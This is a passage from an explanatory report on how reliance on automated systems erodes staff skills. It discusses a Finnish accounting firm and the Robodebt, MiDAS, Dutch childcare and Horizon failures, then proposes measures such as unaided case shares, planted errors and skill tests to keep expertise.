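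Sue had managed fixed assets before the software arrived, so her case is skill erosion. Her colleague Amy had not, and the 2018 paper concludes that she never had the manual skills, which makes hers a case of missed learning. But both women struggled in much the same way once the software was gone.

### Shifting the burden

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain these events with a pattern called "shifting the burden", which they take from the management writer Peter Senge. In this pattern, a problem has both a slow cure and a quick fix. A tired person, for example, can sleep better or drink coffee. Coffee works at once, but it makes bad sleep easier to put up with, so the person does less to improve their sleep and needs more coffee.

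The firm's accountants found the task burdensome. They could ease that burden slowly, by working through cases attentively and getting better at the task, or quickly, by letting the software do it. Relying on the software made them complacent, so they paid less attention and their skill declined. The task would then have been harder to do by hand, which increased their need for the software. They didn't notice the growing difficulty because they didn't have to do the task by hand as long as the software worked.

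A second feedback loop involved the managers. The software made the unit more productive and had no visible drawbacks, so the managers saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants became even less attentive. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think outside pressure can interrupt this loop in professions with strict standards, such as medicine, but it did not do so here.

In the mathematical models described earlier, people lose skill through lack of practice. The accountants also fell behind because the rules kept changing, so even one who had forgotten nothing since 2008 would have been out of date by 2015.

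The loops are an interpretation of the interviews, and nobody has measured how strong each link is. The researchers presented the loops to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found them convincing. This suggests that people in the trade recognise the pattern, but it doesn't test whether the links are causal.

### Why the safeguards failed

The firm had taken some precautions. The software had a help function that showed how it had handled an item, and users could export a spreadsheet that explained a calculation. The accountants rarely used the help function. Amy said, half joking, that the software was so perfect she didn't need to think about such things. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanations may even have encouraged the accountants to rely on the software, because they knew they could look something up if they needed to.

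The vendor and the firm also offered training. Amy often stopped listening during the internal sessions, since the software would apply any new rule anyway. The firm encouraged most accountants to attend external courses but did not require it, and nobody assessed their skills in this area.

The main safeguard was a single accountant, the "key user", who had to attend the external courses, pass on what they taught and help colleagues with difficult cases. This person disliked the decision to drop the software and left the firm soon afterwards. The firm needed the key user's expertise because of the same decision that drove them away, so the loss was not just bad luck. Even before that, the arrangement may have done some harm by giving the other accountants someone to ask and the managers a reason to think the skill was safe.

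### Removing the software

In 2015, senior managers decided to move the firm's accounting onto one standard platform, which had no special functions for fixed assets. They didn't realise how much of the fixed-asset work the old software did. The accountants didn't always know which features to ask for, and the firm did not act on all their requests. Sue recalled that the planners had left out a function they called a "luxury feature", which allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

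After the change, nobody made those allocations. Amy said the accountants hadn't known that the old software made them, or that someone had to. Their lack of expertise therefore affected their daily work and also left them unable to explain to their managers what the new system would be missing.

Some months after the change, according to the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency asked why balance sheets didn't match. Sue remembered it as a year after, and the 2018 paper says that two years of allocations were missing. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. The accountants couldn't correct the errors themselves, so the firm still depended on the vendor whose software it had given up, and paid it to reconstruct the missing amounts and produce correct tax reports. Donna, an accountant, believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

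### Relearning the task

Besides the vendor's consultants, some people at the firm still understood the task. The head of the unit was highly proficient, the team leader had experience of it, and colleagues in other departments could help interpret tax law. The accountants could also still open the old software offline and look at the records of longstanding clients. They compared the software's figures with their own and worked out how it had calculated them, which was enough to solve some of the simpler cases.

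They learned the rest by studying the law, the professional literature and the software's manual. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent them on courses at the Chamber of Commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. The accountants wrote their own manuals as they learned. The head of the unit wanted the team members to hold the knowledge among themselves, and the team leader to help only when they could not manage.

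By mid-2017, about two years after the decision to drop the software, their skills were clearly improving. Mary said she no longer had to check the instructions all the time. But the manual work was still expensive, and the team leader said it used up almost all of the profit margin. Sue, who had previously done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which she disliked.

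Individuals can sometimes recover a skill much faster. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* followed people who had learned to stitch under a microscope and then not practised for a year. On their second attempt after the break, they were as fast as they had been just after training. Their work had also improved in quality, but was still below its earlier level. Someone who judged their recovery by speed alone would have stopped the retraining too soon.

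The accountants had a harder job than these novices, who repeated one exercise and knew exactly what to do. The accountants first had to work out which steps the task involved, under changed rules, while serving clients. How much skill people have left to build on also varies. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, cites one earlier review in which health workers had not completely lost their skills when tested between four months and two years after training, and another that reported a complete loss of simulated shoulder-surgery skills after six months without use. The firm's two years are therefore not a reliable guide to how long recovery usually takes.

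It is also unclear whether the recovery was complete. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that skill rose, but not that it returned to its 2008 level, and nobody tested the accountants. The firm did not get back its key user or the time the software had saved, though it later tried to automate some of the more repetitive work on the new platform. The team leader saw one benefit. He thought the accountants had become better at questioning whether a number made sense, because they now had to understand the task. They had also needed this ability when they used the software, because they were submitting reports they could not properly check.

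*AI Debris* cites the 2018 paper to support its point about withdrawn systems, so the two are not independent evidence. At this firm, withdrawing the system did not restore the skill by itself, but it forced everyone to rebuild it.

### Why managers noticed nothing

The managers could see the quality of the reports, the time they took and whether clients or officials complained. These all looked good while the accountants' skill declined, because they reflected the combined work of the accountants and the software. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, told Athow that the system was in a way "too perfect" (*Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating and lasting impact*, 2025). A company has little reason to consider skill erosion if nothing is going wrong.

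The head of the unit knew the task well and had been at the firm for about two years when it decided to drop the software, but she was still surprised by how little the accountants knew. To find out earlier, she would have had to watch one of them work without the software. The team leader said that the firm had not recognised the danger at the time, but the paper's list of interview themes suggests that someone raised the possibility of skill erosion and that the firm did not act on it.

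Managers elsewhere have reacted in the same way. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* quotes a hospital administrator who asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" When a colleague raised the risk that staff would forget how to think, participants began to describe near-misses they had never connected with lost skill. Everyone can therefore miss the warning signs, even while the tool is still in use.

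### What one firm can show

The case shows in detail how a whole team can lose the ability to do a task while its results remain good, but it can't show how often this happens. The researchers found the firm by chance, and companies seldom talk openly about such failures. Other firms may have dropped similar software without much trouble, in which case nobody would have had a reason to write about them.

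The evidence about skill is also limited. Although there were 25 interviews, only four of the interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and at least one of those had never fully learned the task. Their accounts agreed, but they were looking back over many years. Even the dates are uncertain. The firm had used the software for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper.

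Some of the disruption might have occurred even with skilled staff, because any firm that replaces specialised software with spreadsheets will work more slowly, and a poorly planned change can cause errors. But the change of software doesn't explain why the accountants didn't know that a necessary step existed, or why they needed the vendor to correct the figures. To separate the effects of lost skill from those of the change itself, the researchers suggested comparing similar firms that had all used the same software, some of which had since dropped it.

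The firm's clients and the tax agency had their own reasons to examine the balance sheets and knew enough to see that something was wrong. Without them, the firm might have taken even longer to discover that it had lost the skill. A benefits office often lacks this protection, because a carer may not know the averaging rule.

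## Government failures: missing expertise or missing authority

At the Finnish firm, nobody in the team knew a step was missing until clients and the tax agency complained. Official inquiries into failed government systems, by contrast, often find that people inside the agency knew the system was wrong, but it kept running anyway. In those cases, more training for those people would have changed little.

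An agency lacks expertise when nobody in it can recognise a fault in its system. The problem is authority when the people who recognise the fault can't stop the system, and the people who could stop it don't listen to them. Some bodies have authority only over individual cases. A tribunal can cancel a single debt, but usually only a minister, a top official or a higher court can end the use of the method that produced it.

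A rough test of whether an agency lacked expertise or authority is to imagine that it had employed one more well-trained officer, with no more power than her colleagues. If the system would have kept running anyway, expertise was not the main shortage. Applying the test requires knowing what the system did, who could have known it was wrong, whether anyone did know, whether they could have stopped it, and what had happened to experienced staff beforehand. Inquiries usually cover staffing least, probably because their main purpose is to establish who was responsible.

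### How Robodebt calculated debts

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, which they reported themselves. Robodebt compared these reports with the annual income that employers had declared to the tax office. If a person did not explain a discrepancy, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's actual income in each fortnight.

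Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses his job and lives on benefits from January to June (invented figures). He correctly reports that he earned nothing while on benefits. His employer tells the tax office only that he earned A$13,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June. The software spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it assumes that he earned A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when he had no job. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight, Centrelink appears to have overpaid him by A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. With the scheme's 10% penalty, he gets a demand for A$2,860, although he owes nothing.

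The software would not have made this mistake if the employer had given the exact dates of his job. But employers did not have to give anything more precise than the financial year.

Averaging income can be appropriate, and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions erred by doing it too rarely. But Australian law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, so the Department of Human Services could use an average only where other evidence showed that it matched what the person had earned.

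DHS officers had been applying this rule for years. The Robodebt Royal Commission describes the older process in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Each year DHS selected about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. A compliance officer searched each file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay information. Officers sometimes averaged income, often after the person had agreed that the result reflected what they had really earned.

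From September 2016, Robodebt sent out about 20,000 letters a week. People now had to go online and disprove the figure themselves. Some had to do this for jobs they had left five years earlier, but DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. DHS left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’* reports that Annette Musolino, formerly the department's chief lawyer, told the commission that the step in which staff got payslips from employers "had been removed".

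By late January 2017, 76% of the people in the online system, or 99,404, had debts based on averaging. DHS could have predicted this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. In most of the averaging cases, no officer checked the calculation before it became a debt, so Robodebt was no longer strictly a recommendation system, and nobody had the job of overriding it.

### Warnings that changed nothing

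DHS's first outline of the scheme, in June 2014, did not identify the law as an obstacle, according to LSJ. Later that year, the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, consulted its own lawyers. They were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation, and policy advice from the same time said the resulting debts might be wrong. So the government had the relevant expertise before the scheme began, but in a different department from the one that designed the software.

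DHS initially passed the warning on, telling ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need a change in the law. Less than three weeks later, the draft proposal for cabinet said that no change was necessary and did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a general manager at DHS had intentionally misled DSS officers while this proposal was being prepared.

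Some of Centrelink's own staff also saw that something was wrong. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions between 2014 and 2017, told the Royal Commission that the basis of the debts "seemed bizarre or magical", as Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. Whenever he and his colleagues raised concerns, managers replied that the system was working as intended. Another employee, with more than 20 years' service, complained to senior managers that the debts might be wrong. Centrelink formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt problems, so it lost her experience in the cases where it was most relevant.

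The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, had more independence than these employees but depended on the departments for information. During his investigation in early 2017, DSS gave him new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort and cited no legislation or case law. He had to press for the 2014 advice, and officials sent it while falsely claiming that DHS had since changed the process. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled him. In April 2017 he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful, which made it harder to challenge.

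Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, had authority, but only over individual cases. Several of them cancelled debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned. DHS followed the tribunal's directions for the people concerned and otherwise ignored the rulings. The rulings were easier to ignore because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so a person with a similar debt would probably never have heard of them.

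In August 2018, an outside law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. DSS neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. Two people took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019, and the government asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser on such questions, for an opinion. He advised in September 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. In November, five years after DSS's lawyers had raised much the same point, the government stopped relying on averages alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.75 billion.

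One more skilled officer would have made little difference at any point in this sequence. The Solicitor-General's opinion added certainty, but the government acted on it mainly because it faced a court case it expected to lose. Experts can also adjust their advice to suit managers. Neilson (2023) reports in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the Royal Commission called the departments' legal teams "compromised". Hiring more lawyers into the same teams would therefore not have been enough to solve the problem.

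### What had happened to Centrelink's experienced staff

Some signs suggest that Centrelink's expertise had weakened. According to The Canberra Times, it eventually disbanded its internal training academy. The Royal Commission recommended exploring a new "Knowledge College" based on the academy. Baker said that DHS gave staff no training in how to review the averaged debts. When the online system failed, DHS brought in many people on short contracts or from labour-hire firms to deal with enquiries. These workers probably had little chance to learn the older way of checking a debt, because Robodebt had replaced it.

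None of this shows that a loss of skill caused the scheme. The academy's closure would matter if people trained there were better at spotting unlawful debts, but nobody appears to have compared them with later recruits. Experienced staff such as Baker recognised the problem without any training in the new method, because its results conflicted with what they knew from earlier work.

The senior officials responsible were also experienced. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reports that the commission described those under investigation as highly experienced people with "impeccable professional reputations". They may still have lacked domain expertise, because a long-serving senior manager does not necessarily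 know how to decide a benefit claim. But they had colleagues who could have explained the fault to them. The same inquiry found that intimidating leaders had made employees feel unable to raise risks (The New Daily, 2024).

Expertise can also decline because an agency ignores the people who have it. Donnelly, the national secretary of the union that represents Centrelink staff, claims that Robodebt finally drove hundreds and perhaps thousands of employees to leave. A union has reasons to emphasise such losses, and no inquiry has confirmed the number. The mechanism is still plausible, because when an office cautions staff who object, those most likely to object have the most reason to leave. Their departure may then make the office less able to recognise the next fault. If this happened at Centrelink, the loss of expertise would be a consequence of Robodebt, but an inquiry that counted experienced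 staff only after the event could easily mistake it for a cause.

### What Australia did afterwards

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Some concerned expertise, such as training staff and requiring senior executives at Services Australia, which replaced DHS, to spend time serving the public. Others were meant to make it harder to ignore people who already knew about a problem. The commission recommended that the agency consult front-line staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback, that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

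The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed the recommendations on front-line consultation and feedback as implemented by November 2024. It listed work on a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, and on a body to monitor and audit them, as ongoing. The government was assessing its own progress, and a feedback process can exist without anyone acting on the feedback. A better test would be whether managers have changed or stopped a system after staff objected to it.

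InDaily's *Centrelink staff boost after robodebt royal commission* (2023) reports that the government also announced 3,000 extra staff for Centrelink and Medicare, the public health insurer. The extra staff may give officers more time for each case, but new recruits don't immediately replace people who had spent years checking debts.

The Royal Commission warned that reform would depend on the government of the day, because "culture is set from the top down". ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform* later examined what agencies told their staff about the lessons of Robodebt. Many leaders played down the need to learn from it, and only four departments openly addressed officials' tendency to be too responsive to ministers, but Services Australia did better than most, with open discussions among staff.

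The anti-corruption commission finished its investigation in 2026. Besides the two officials who had misled others, it investigated four people and found that they had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used as evidence in a criminal court. It also made no new recommendations because the government had already changed how it prepares budget proposals and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. The victims reopened their claim using evidence from the Royal Commission. The government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

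### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had an understandable reason to automate its unemployment insurance. The state's Auditor General estimated that mistakes and fraud at the unemployment office had cost $260 million while the office struggled with a surge of claims during the Great Recession (Michigan Public, 2011). In late 2013, the state began using a computer system, MiDAS, to process claims and detect fraud.

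By mid-2015, MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of them and concluded that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate applies to cases the computer had decided. The rate may not hold for the cases the state had not yet reviewed, and it doesn't cover claims that MiDAS never flagged. Still, Bridge Michigan reports that the system accused 40,000 people with valid claims of receiving improper payments, and that many had to pay the money back.

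According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS was "designed to operate without human oversight". Because 93% of its findings were wrong, an examiner who opened two files at random would have had a 99.5% chance of encountering at least one false accusation. To recognise it, she might have had to call the claimant or the employer, but she would not have needed the alertness required to catch one error in fifty. A monthly check of a few dozen files would almost certainly have exposed the problem, so the simplest explanation is that the agency had stopped making routine checks.

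Press accounts also describe large job cuts at the agency around the time MiDAS started. If the people who left were experienced fraud examiners, the agency lost both staff time to check findings and the people best able to notice that there were implausibly many. But the size of the cuts doesn't show who left or what they knew. It is also unclear whether anyone who stayed had doubts or whether managers listened, because the number of wrong findings doesn't show either.

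In 2017 the state agreed to sweeping reforms, and it later awarded a $78 million contract to the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From the early 2010s, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a risk model to select claims that might involve fraud. Officials then examined those claims, so the model was a recommendation system. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax authority had broken privacy law and that the model had relied on discriminatory indicators.

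As with the faulty RisCanvi scale, an official could hardly have discovered the discrimination from a single file. Detecting it required technical expertise and access to the data in bulk.

Much of the damage, however, came from what officials did after the selection. Under the rules of the time, even an honest mistake could lead the authority to demand repayment of everything a family had received. For example, a family that had received €12,000 but could not prove it had paid €200 of its own share of the childcare costs might have to repay all of it (invented figures). Thousands of families fell into debt, and the authorities took some children into care. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in 2019.

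Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits service, recognised part of the problem much earlier. In March 2017 she wrote a memo about a group of parents whose payments the service had stopped while it investigated a childminding agency. She concluded that the service had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary committee reported that the families had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month.

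Palmen's criticism concerned how officials had treated the families, so she did not need to understand the risk model to make it. She had the domain expertise and access to the evidence, and she put her conclusion in writing, but she lacked the power to make the service act on it. A second adviser with the same skills and position would probably not have changed the outcome. The affair is therefore poor evidence of skill loss, at least on the treatment of families. A lack of technical expertise may have mattered more for the model itself, although that would not be skill loss if the service never had the expertise.

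### Horizon and dependence on a vendor

Britain's Post Office scandal is a useful contrast because the software involved, Horizon, did not propose decisions. From 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the technology company Fujitsu, to record each branch's transactions and calculate how much money the branch should have. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the person who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of people. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

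Many of these people kept careful accounts and knew that the figures were wrong, so their bookkeeping skills had not eroded. But they could not inspect the software or all the data behind it. The Post Office could not properly check the software or data either, because it relied on Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, to explain how the system worked and to supply expert evidence for prosecutions. Anyone who questioned Horizon was in effect asking Fujitsu to find fault with its own product.

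Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, recommends changing how the British government buys AI so that public bodies don't become locked in to a vendor. This would help them replace a faulty system, but they also need people who can test the system independently to discover the fault. Even that expertise might not have been enough at the Post Office, where some employees knew that the Horizon system could make errors but the organisation kept defending Horizon's reliability.

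### Comparing the four cases

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | Averaged income and created debts | Made fraud findings | Selected claims for fraud checks | Kept branch accounts and showed shortfalls |
| Who could have known it was wrong | Benefits officers, lawyers, tribunal members | Anyone who checked a few files | Analysts for the model; officials and lawyers for the treatment of families | People running branches, Fujitsu's engineers |
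| Whether anyone knew | Yes, before it began | Unclear | Yes, about the treatment of some families | Yes |
| Whether they could stop it | Only in single cases, until the courts became involved | Unclear, with no routine human check | No | Those running branches could not |
| Experienced staff beforehand | Training academy closed, date unclear | Reported job cuts | No clear evidence of loss | Branches kept their skills, but the Post Office relied on Fujitsu |
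| Main shortage | Authority | Human checks, possibly expertise | Authority | Independent technical expertise, and a willingness to listen |

MiDAS fits the skill-loss account best, because the agency apparently cut staff as it introduced a system that worked without them, and the errors that followed would have been easy to find. It is still weak evidence, because no one measured the examiners' skills before or after, and the agency may have had capable people who never saw the files. The Dutch affair supports the account least, since a competent adviser identified the wrong and her superiors did not correct it. Robodebt falls in between, but the record of warnings is much stronger than the evidence of lost skill.

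In both Robodebt and MiDAS, the agency took checking away from its staff all at once, whereas the Finnish accountants lost their skill gradually while they were still formally responsible for the task. Removing officers' checks can cause enormous harm within months, long before the officers have had time to forget how to do them. They would lose the skill only later, if the system lasted long enough.

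These cases probably make ignored warnings look more typical than they are. An inquiry with legal powers can find almost any doubt that someone wrote down, and the Royal Commission received more than 958,000 documents. Warnings also stand out more in hindsight. At the time, they may have been among dozens of objections to a large project, many of them mistaken. More importantly, a government rarely sets up an inquiry unless somebody has noticed a serious problem and kept complaining about it. If an agency had lost so much expertise that neither its staff nor the people it served could recognise an error, an inquiry would be less likely, and it would have fewer warnings to find. Four scandals therefore can't show how often governments lack expertise compared with how often they lack authority.

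Expertise was still useful, even though warnings were ignored. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, published a legal critique of Robodebt's averaging. A tribunal member relied on it in a decision that led DSS to seek the 2018 outside opinion. The department shelved that opinion, but lawyers outside government kept challenging the method until two cases reached the Federal Court. They could do this because enough people outside DHS still knew how to work out a benefit from someone's actual fortnightly earnings.

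## Keeping skills among the people who use the system

Robodebt's critics outside the government knew how to calculate a benefit because their jobs required it. In an agency where software does the calculation, managers have to arrange for staff to practise it, which takes time they could spend on other cases. Managers therefore first need to decide which skills are worth keeping.

### Skills that can lapse

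People who check a good system can make its results worse. Singh and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger partner. Singh and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. Green cites evidence that US judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and that they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

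These results are a good argument against asking staff to second-guess every recommendation, but a weaker one against keeping the skill. A person with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than the person alone, and someone has to be able to find out whether the person or the AI is better at a given task. We can also learn little from the experiments about what happens when a system is down, or when it has been working from the wrong data for a month. For doctors who give too much weight to their first impression, Dai and Singh, in a 2025 model that Singh and colleagues cite, recommend having the AI screen low-risk patients and give a second opinion on high-risk ones. An office could do something similar by letting most recommendations through while a few skilled people check samples, hear appeals and stand ready to take over.

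A skill is worth keeping if the organisation remains answerable for the decisions, the system can fail, and no other check would catch the failure. Recognising when to average a carer's earnings meets all three conditions. The department has to justify the debt, the alert can lead to a debt the carer doesn't owe, and the carer may not know the rule. Dividing £960 by five doesn't meet the second condition, because a calculator is reliable enough, and reading handwritten bank account numbers doesn't meet the third if the bank rejects nearly all the wrong ones.

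Every system can fail, so the second condition requires judging how often failures happen and how much harm they do, compared with the burden of practice. Under the third condition, a check counts only if the people who carry it out have kept the skill themselves. A tribunal whose members had learned the work from the same software would add little.

Even when a skill passes the test, only five people out of fifty may need to keep it. When managers are unsure, they should lean towards keeping the skill, because they can stop the practice at any time but may need years to rebuild it. The Finnish accountants were still relearning their skills about two years after their firm decided to drop its software.

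### A minimum unaided share

The most direct measure is to have staff decide a fixed share of cases without seeing the recommendation. The software should choose these cases at random, because officers might choose easy ones and managers might skip the exercise in busy months. After the officer decides, the software can compare her decision with its recommendation and send any disagreement to a second officer. This protects the claimant and gives the first officer feedback she would otherwise rarely get.

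In an invented example, an office receives 10,000 recommendations a year and hides 2,000 of them from its 20 officers, who decide those cases alone. If deciding a case alone takes 30 minutes longer than reviewing a recommendation, the office needs 1,000 extra staff hours a year, or about 60% of a full-time post. Each officer decides 100 cases this way, about two a week, and spends an extra 50 hours a year on them.

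Whether the time is well spent depends on how much practice improves officers' checking of the other 8,000 cases. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and officers who are out of practice catch 30% of the errors, 280 wrong decisions get through each year across all 10,000 cases. If practice raised the catch rate to 70%, 96 would get through among the 8,000. If officers working alone got 6% of the 2,000 unaided cases wrong, there would be another 120 wrong decisions, for a total of 216. The office would have avoided 64 wrong decisions and spent about 16 hours of practice on each. If officers got more than 9.2% of the unaided cases wrong, claimants would be worse off than without the practice, unless the second officer corrected enough of the mistakes.

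Nobody knows what share of unaided work is enough. The mathematical models described earlier suggest a fifth to a quarter, but they are based on very little data. The colonoscopy studies conflict. In the Polish clinics, doctors worked without the software in 47% of the examinations counted after its introduction, and their unaided detection rate still fell. In the Japanese hospital, where half the examination rooms had the software, unaided detection did not fall over three years. An office should therefore treat 20% as a starting point and change it if tests show that skill is falling.

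The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. An officer who receives an alert without a proposed debt practises averaging but not finding the files that need it, just as a pilot who flies by hand with the map display on gets little practice in navigation. Some of the unaided cases should therefore come from files the system did not flag.

### Judgement before recommendation

To counter automation bias, an office can also ask the officer to write down her own decision before she sees the software's recommendation, and then let her change her mind. Green, who doubts most forms of human oversight, cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved decisions made with an algorithm. The oil company Shell similarly requires early-career employees to frame a problem before they use AI, according to a Boston Consulting Group report cited by Singh and colleagues.

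If the officer does this properly, it takes as long as deciding the case alone. Doing it for all 10,000 cases would take 5,000 hours and cancel out the time the software saves. It is more realistic for a sample, or for types of case in which a mistake does serious harm. The officer knows that a recommendation will follow, so she may enter a quick guess. The office can detect this by comparing her first answers with her decisions in cases where no recommendation follows. If the first answers are much less accurate, she isn't really practising.

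### Planted errors

An office can plant errors to measure how many its staff catch. An experienced officer copies closed files, attaches recommendations she knows are wrong, and adds the copies to the ordinary queue. If a colleague accepts one of these recommendations, the software stops the decision before it takes effect and shows the colleague the mistake. Airport security uses the same idea when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

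Planting errors lets the office measure the share of wrong recommendations that staff catch, which its override log does not show. With 200 planted errors a year, a measured rate of 70% would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Individual results would be too imprecise to judge officers by. An officer who caught seven out of ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere between 35% and 93%, so a ranking of staff based on these results would mostly reflect luck.

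Planting errors may also keep people alert. If the software's error rate falls from 4% to 2%, an officer who reviews 500 recommendations a year meets about 10 errors instead of 20, and ten planted ones would bring the total back to 20. But officers who expect planted errors may start to reject correct recommendations, so the office has to count those rejections too. The planted errors must also resemble the system's real ones, including kinds that nobody has noticed yet, which is difficult. They are most useful for testing whether staff still catch familiar mistakes.

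Training people to be vigilant is a poor substitute for maintaining their skills. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

### Staged access for juniors

Recruits need a different measure because they have no skill to maintain yet. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that require people to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, or that grant access in stages. A benefits office might have recruits decide simple cases of fluctuating pay alone, then give them software that offers hints, and later show them full recommendations.

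The experiment with Turkish pupils supports this order, since hints harmed their learning less than direct answers did. But it did not test staged access in a workplace and can't show how many cases a recruit needs. An office would therefore do better to grant access when a recruit passes a test than after a fixed number of cases.

Staged access is expensive because AI tends to help beginners most. Singh and colleagues cite a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which the gains were concentrated among less experienced agents, while quality fell slightly among the most skilled. An employer that withholds the software from recruits therefore gives up the largest immediate gain. It may also lose its investment in recruits who leave once trained.

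Experienced staff need something similar when the rules change. The office could wait a few months before turning on recommendations under a new rule, at least for the officers who will later train others.

### Rotation

Rotation moves people between work with the system and work without it. An officer might spend three months a year in the team that reconsiders disputed decisions. There she would learn how some of the original decisions went wrong, which front-line officers seldom do. Rotation also spreads knowledge, so an organisation doesn't depend on one person the way the Finnish firm depended on its key user.

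The evidence for rotation is indirect. The Polish and Japanese doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, but neither study tested rotation as a policy. In Lambiotte's simulations, skill had more influence when it was held by people who never used AI, which is a reason not to rotate everyone. A sensible compromise is to keep several permanent specialists and rotate others through their team, so that the specialists have successors. Handovers take time, however, and an officer who moves too often may never become good at any job.

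### Skill tests and rehearsals

In a skill test, officers decide a set of closed files without seeing the software's recommendations, and the office compares their answers with those agreed by a panel of experts. The files should be new each year but similar in difficulty, so that the office can compare the results with a baseline from before it adopted the software.

Tests are necessary because people can't reliably judge their own skill. LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a reflection by five master's students, makes this point and recommends that teams audit their skills together, since a group may see gaps that its members miss. This could help, but it isn't enough, because a whole team can share the same gap. None of the Finnish accountants knew that their software had been allocating depreciation differences, so discussing their skills would not have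 revealed it. Someone from outside the team should therefore set some of the test questions.

A rehearsal tests the whole organisation by switching the system off for a week each year and having the office do all its work without it. The office may discover that an essential number exists only inside the software, that the manual is out of date, or that the one person who knows a step is on holiday. It is far better off learning this while the system is still available for comparison. A manager who has seen the office work without the system can also suspend it with more confidence if it turns out to be faulty. But one week is only 2% of the year's work, too little to keep anyone in practice.

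The costs of these measures differ widely. The figures below are invented, for the same office of 20 officers and 10,000 recommendations a year.

| Measure | Assumption | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first in every case | 10,000 cases, 30 extra minutes each | 5,000 |
| Unaided share of 20% | 2,000 cases, 30 extra minutes each | 1,000 |
| Staged access | 4 recruits, 150 cases each, 30 extra minutes per case | 300 |
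| Planted errors | 200 files, 30 minutes each to prepare and review | 100 |
| One-week rehearsal | 200 cases, 30 extra minutes each | 100 |
| Annual skill test | 20 officers, 4 hours each | 80 |

The cheaper measures mostly detect lost skill, while the expensive ones preserve or build it. An office with little money could start with the annual test and pay for staff to do a larger share of the work without the system only if the results got worse. This would be reasonable for skills that people can relearn quickly, but risky for those that take years.

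### Central banks and regulators

The LSE students also compared what public institutions do. They report that central banks, regulators and government bodies have put a lot of effort into helping staff use AI well and safely, through tiered training, competency frameworks, learning platforms and programme evaluations. These bodies know that skills might decline, but few appear to monitor whether they are declining.

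This is weak evidence. The students discussed some of their ideas with a small group of Bank of England staff but based their argument on existing literature. They don't name the other institutions or explain how they compared them, and an institution may test its staff without telling outsiders. The finding is still plausible because a training department can easily count how many people have completed an AI course. Testing whether an economist can still build a forecast alone takes more work and may produce an unwelcome result.

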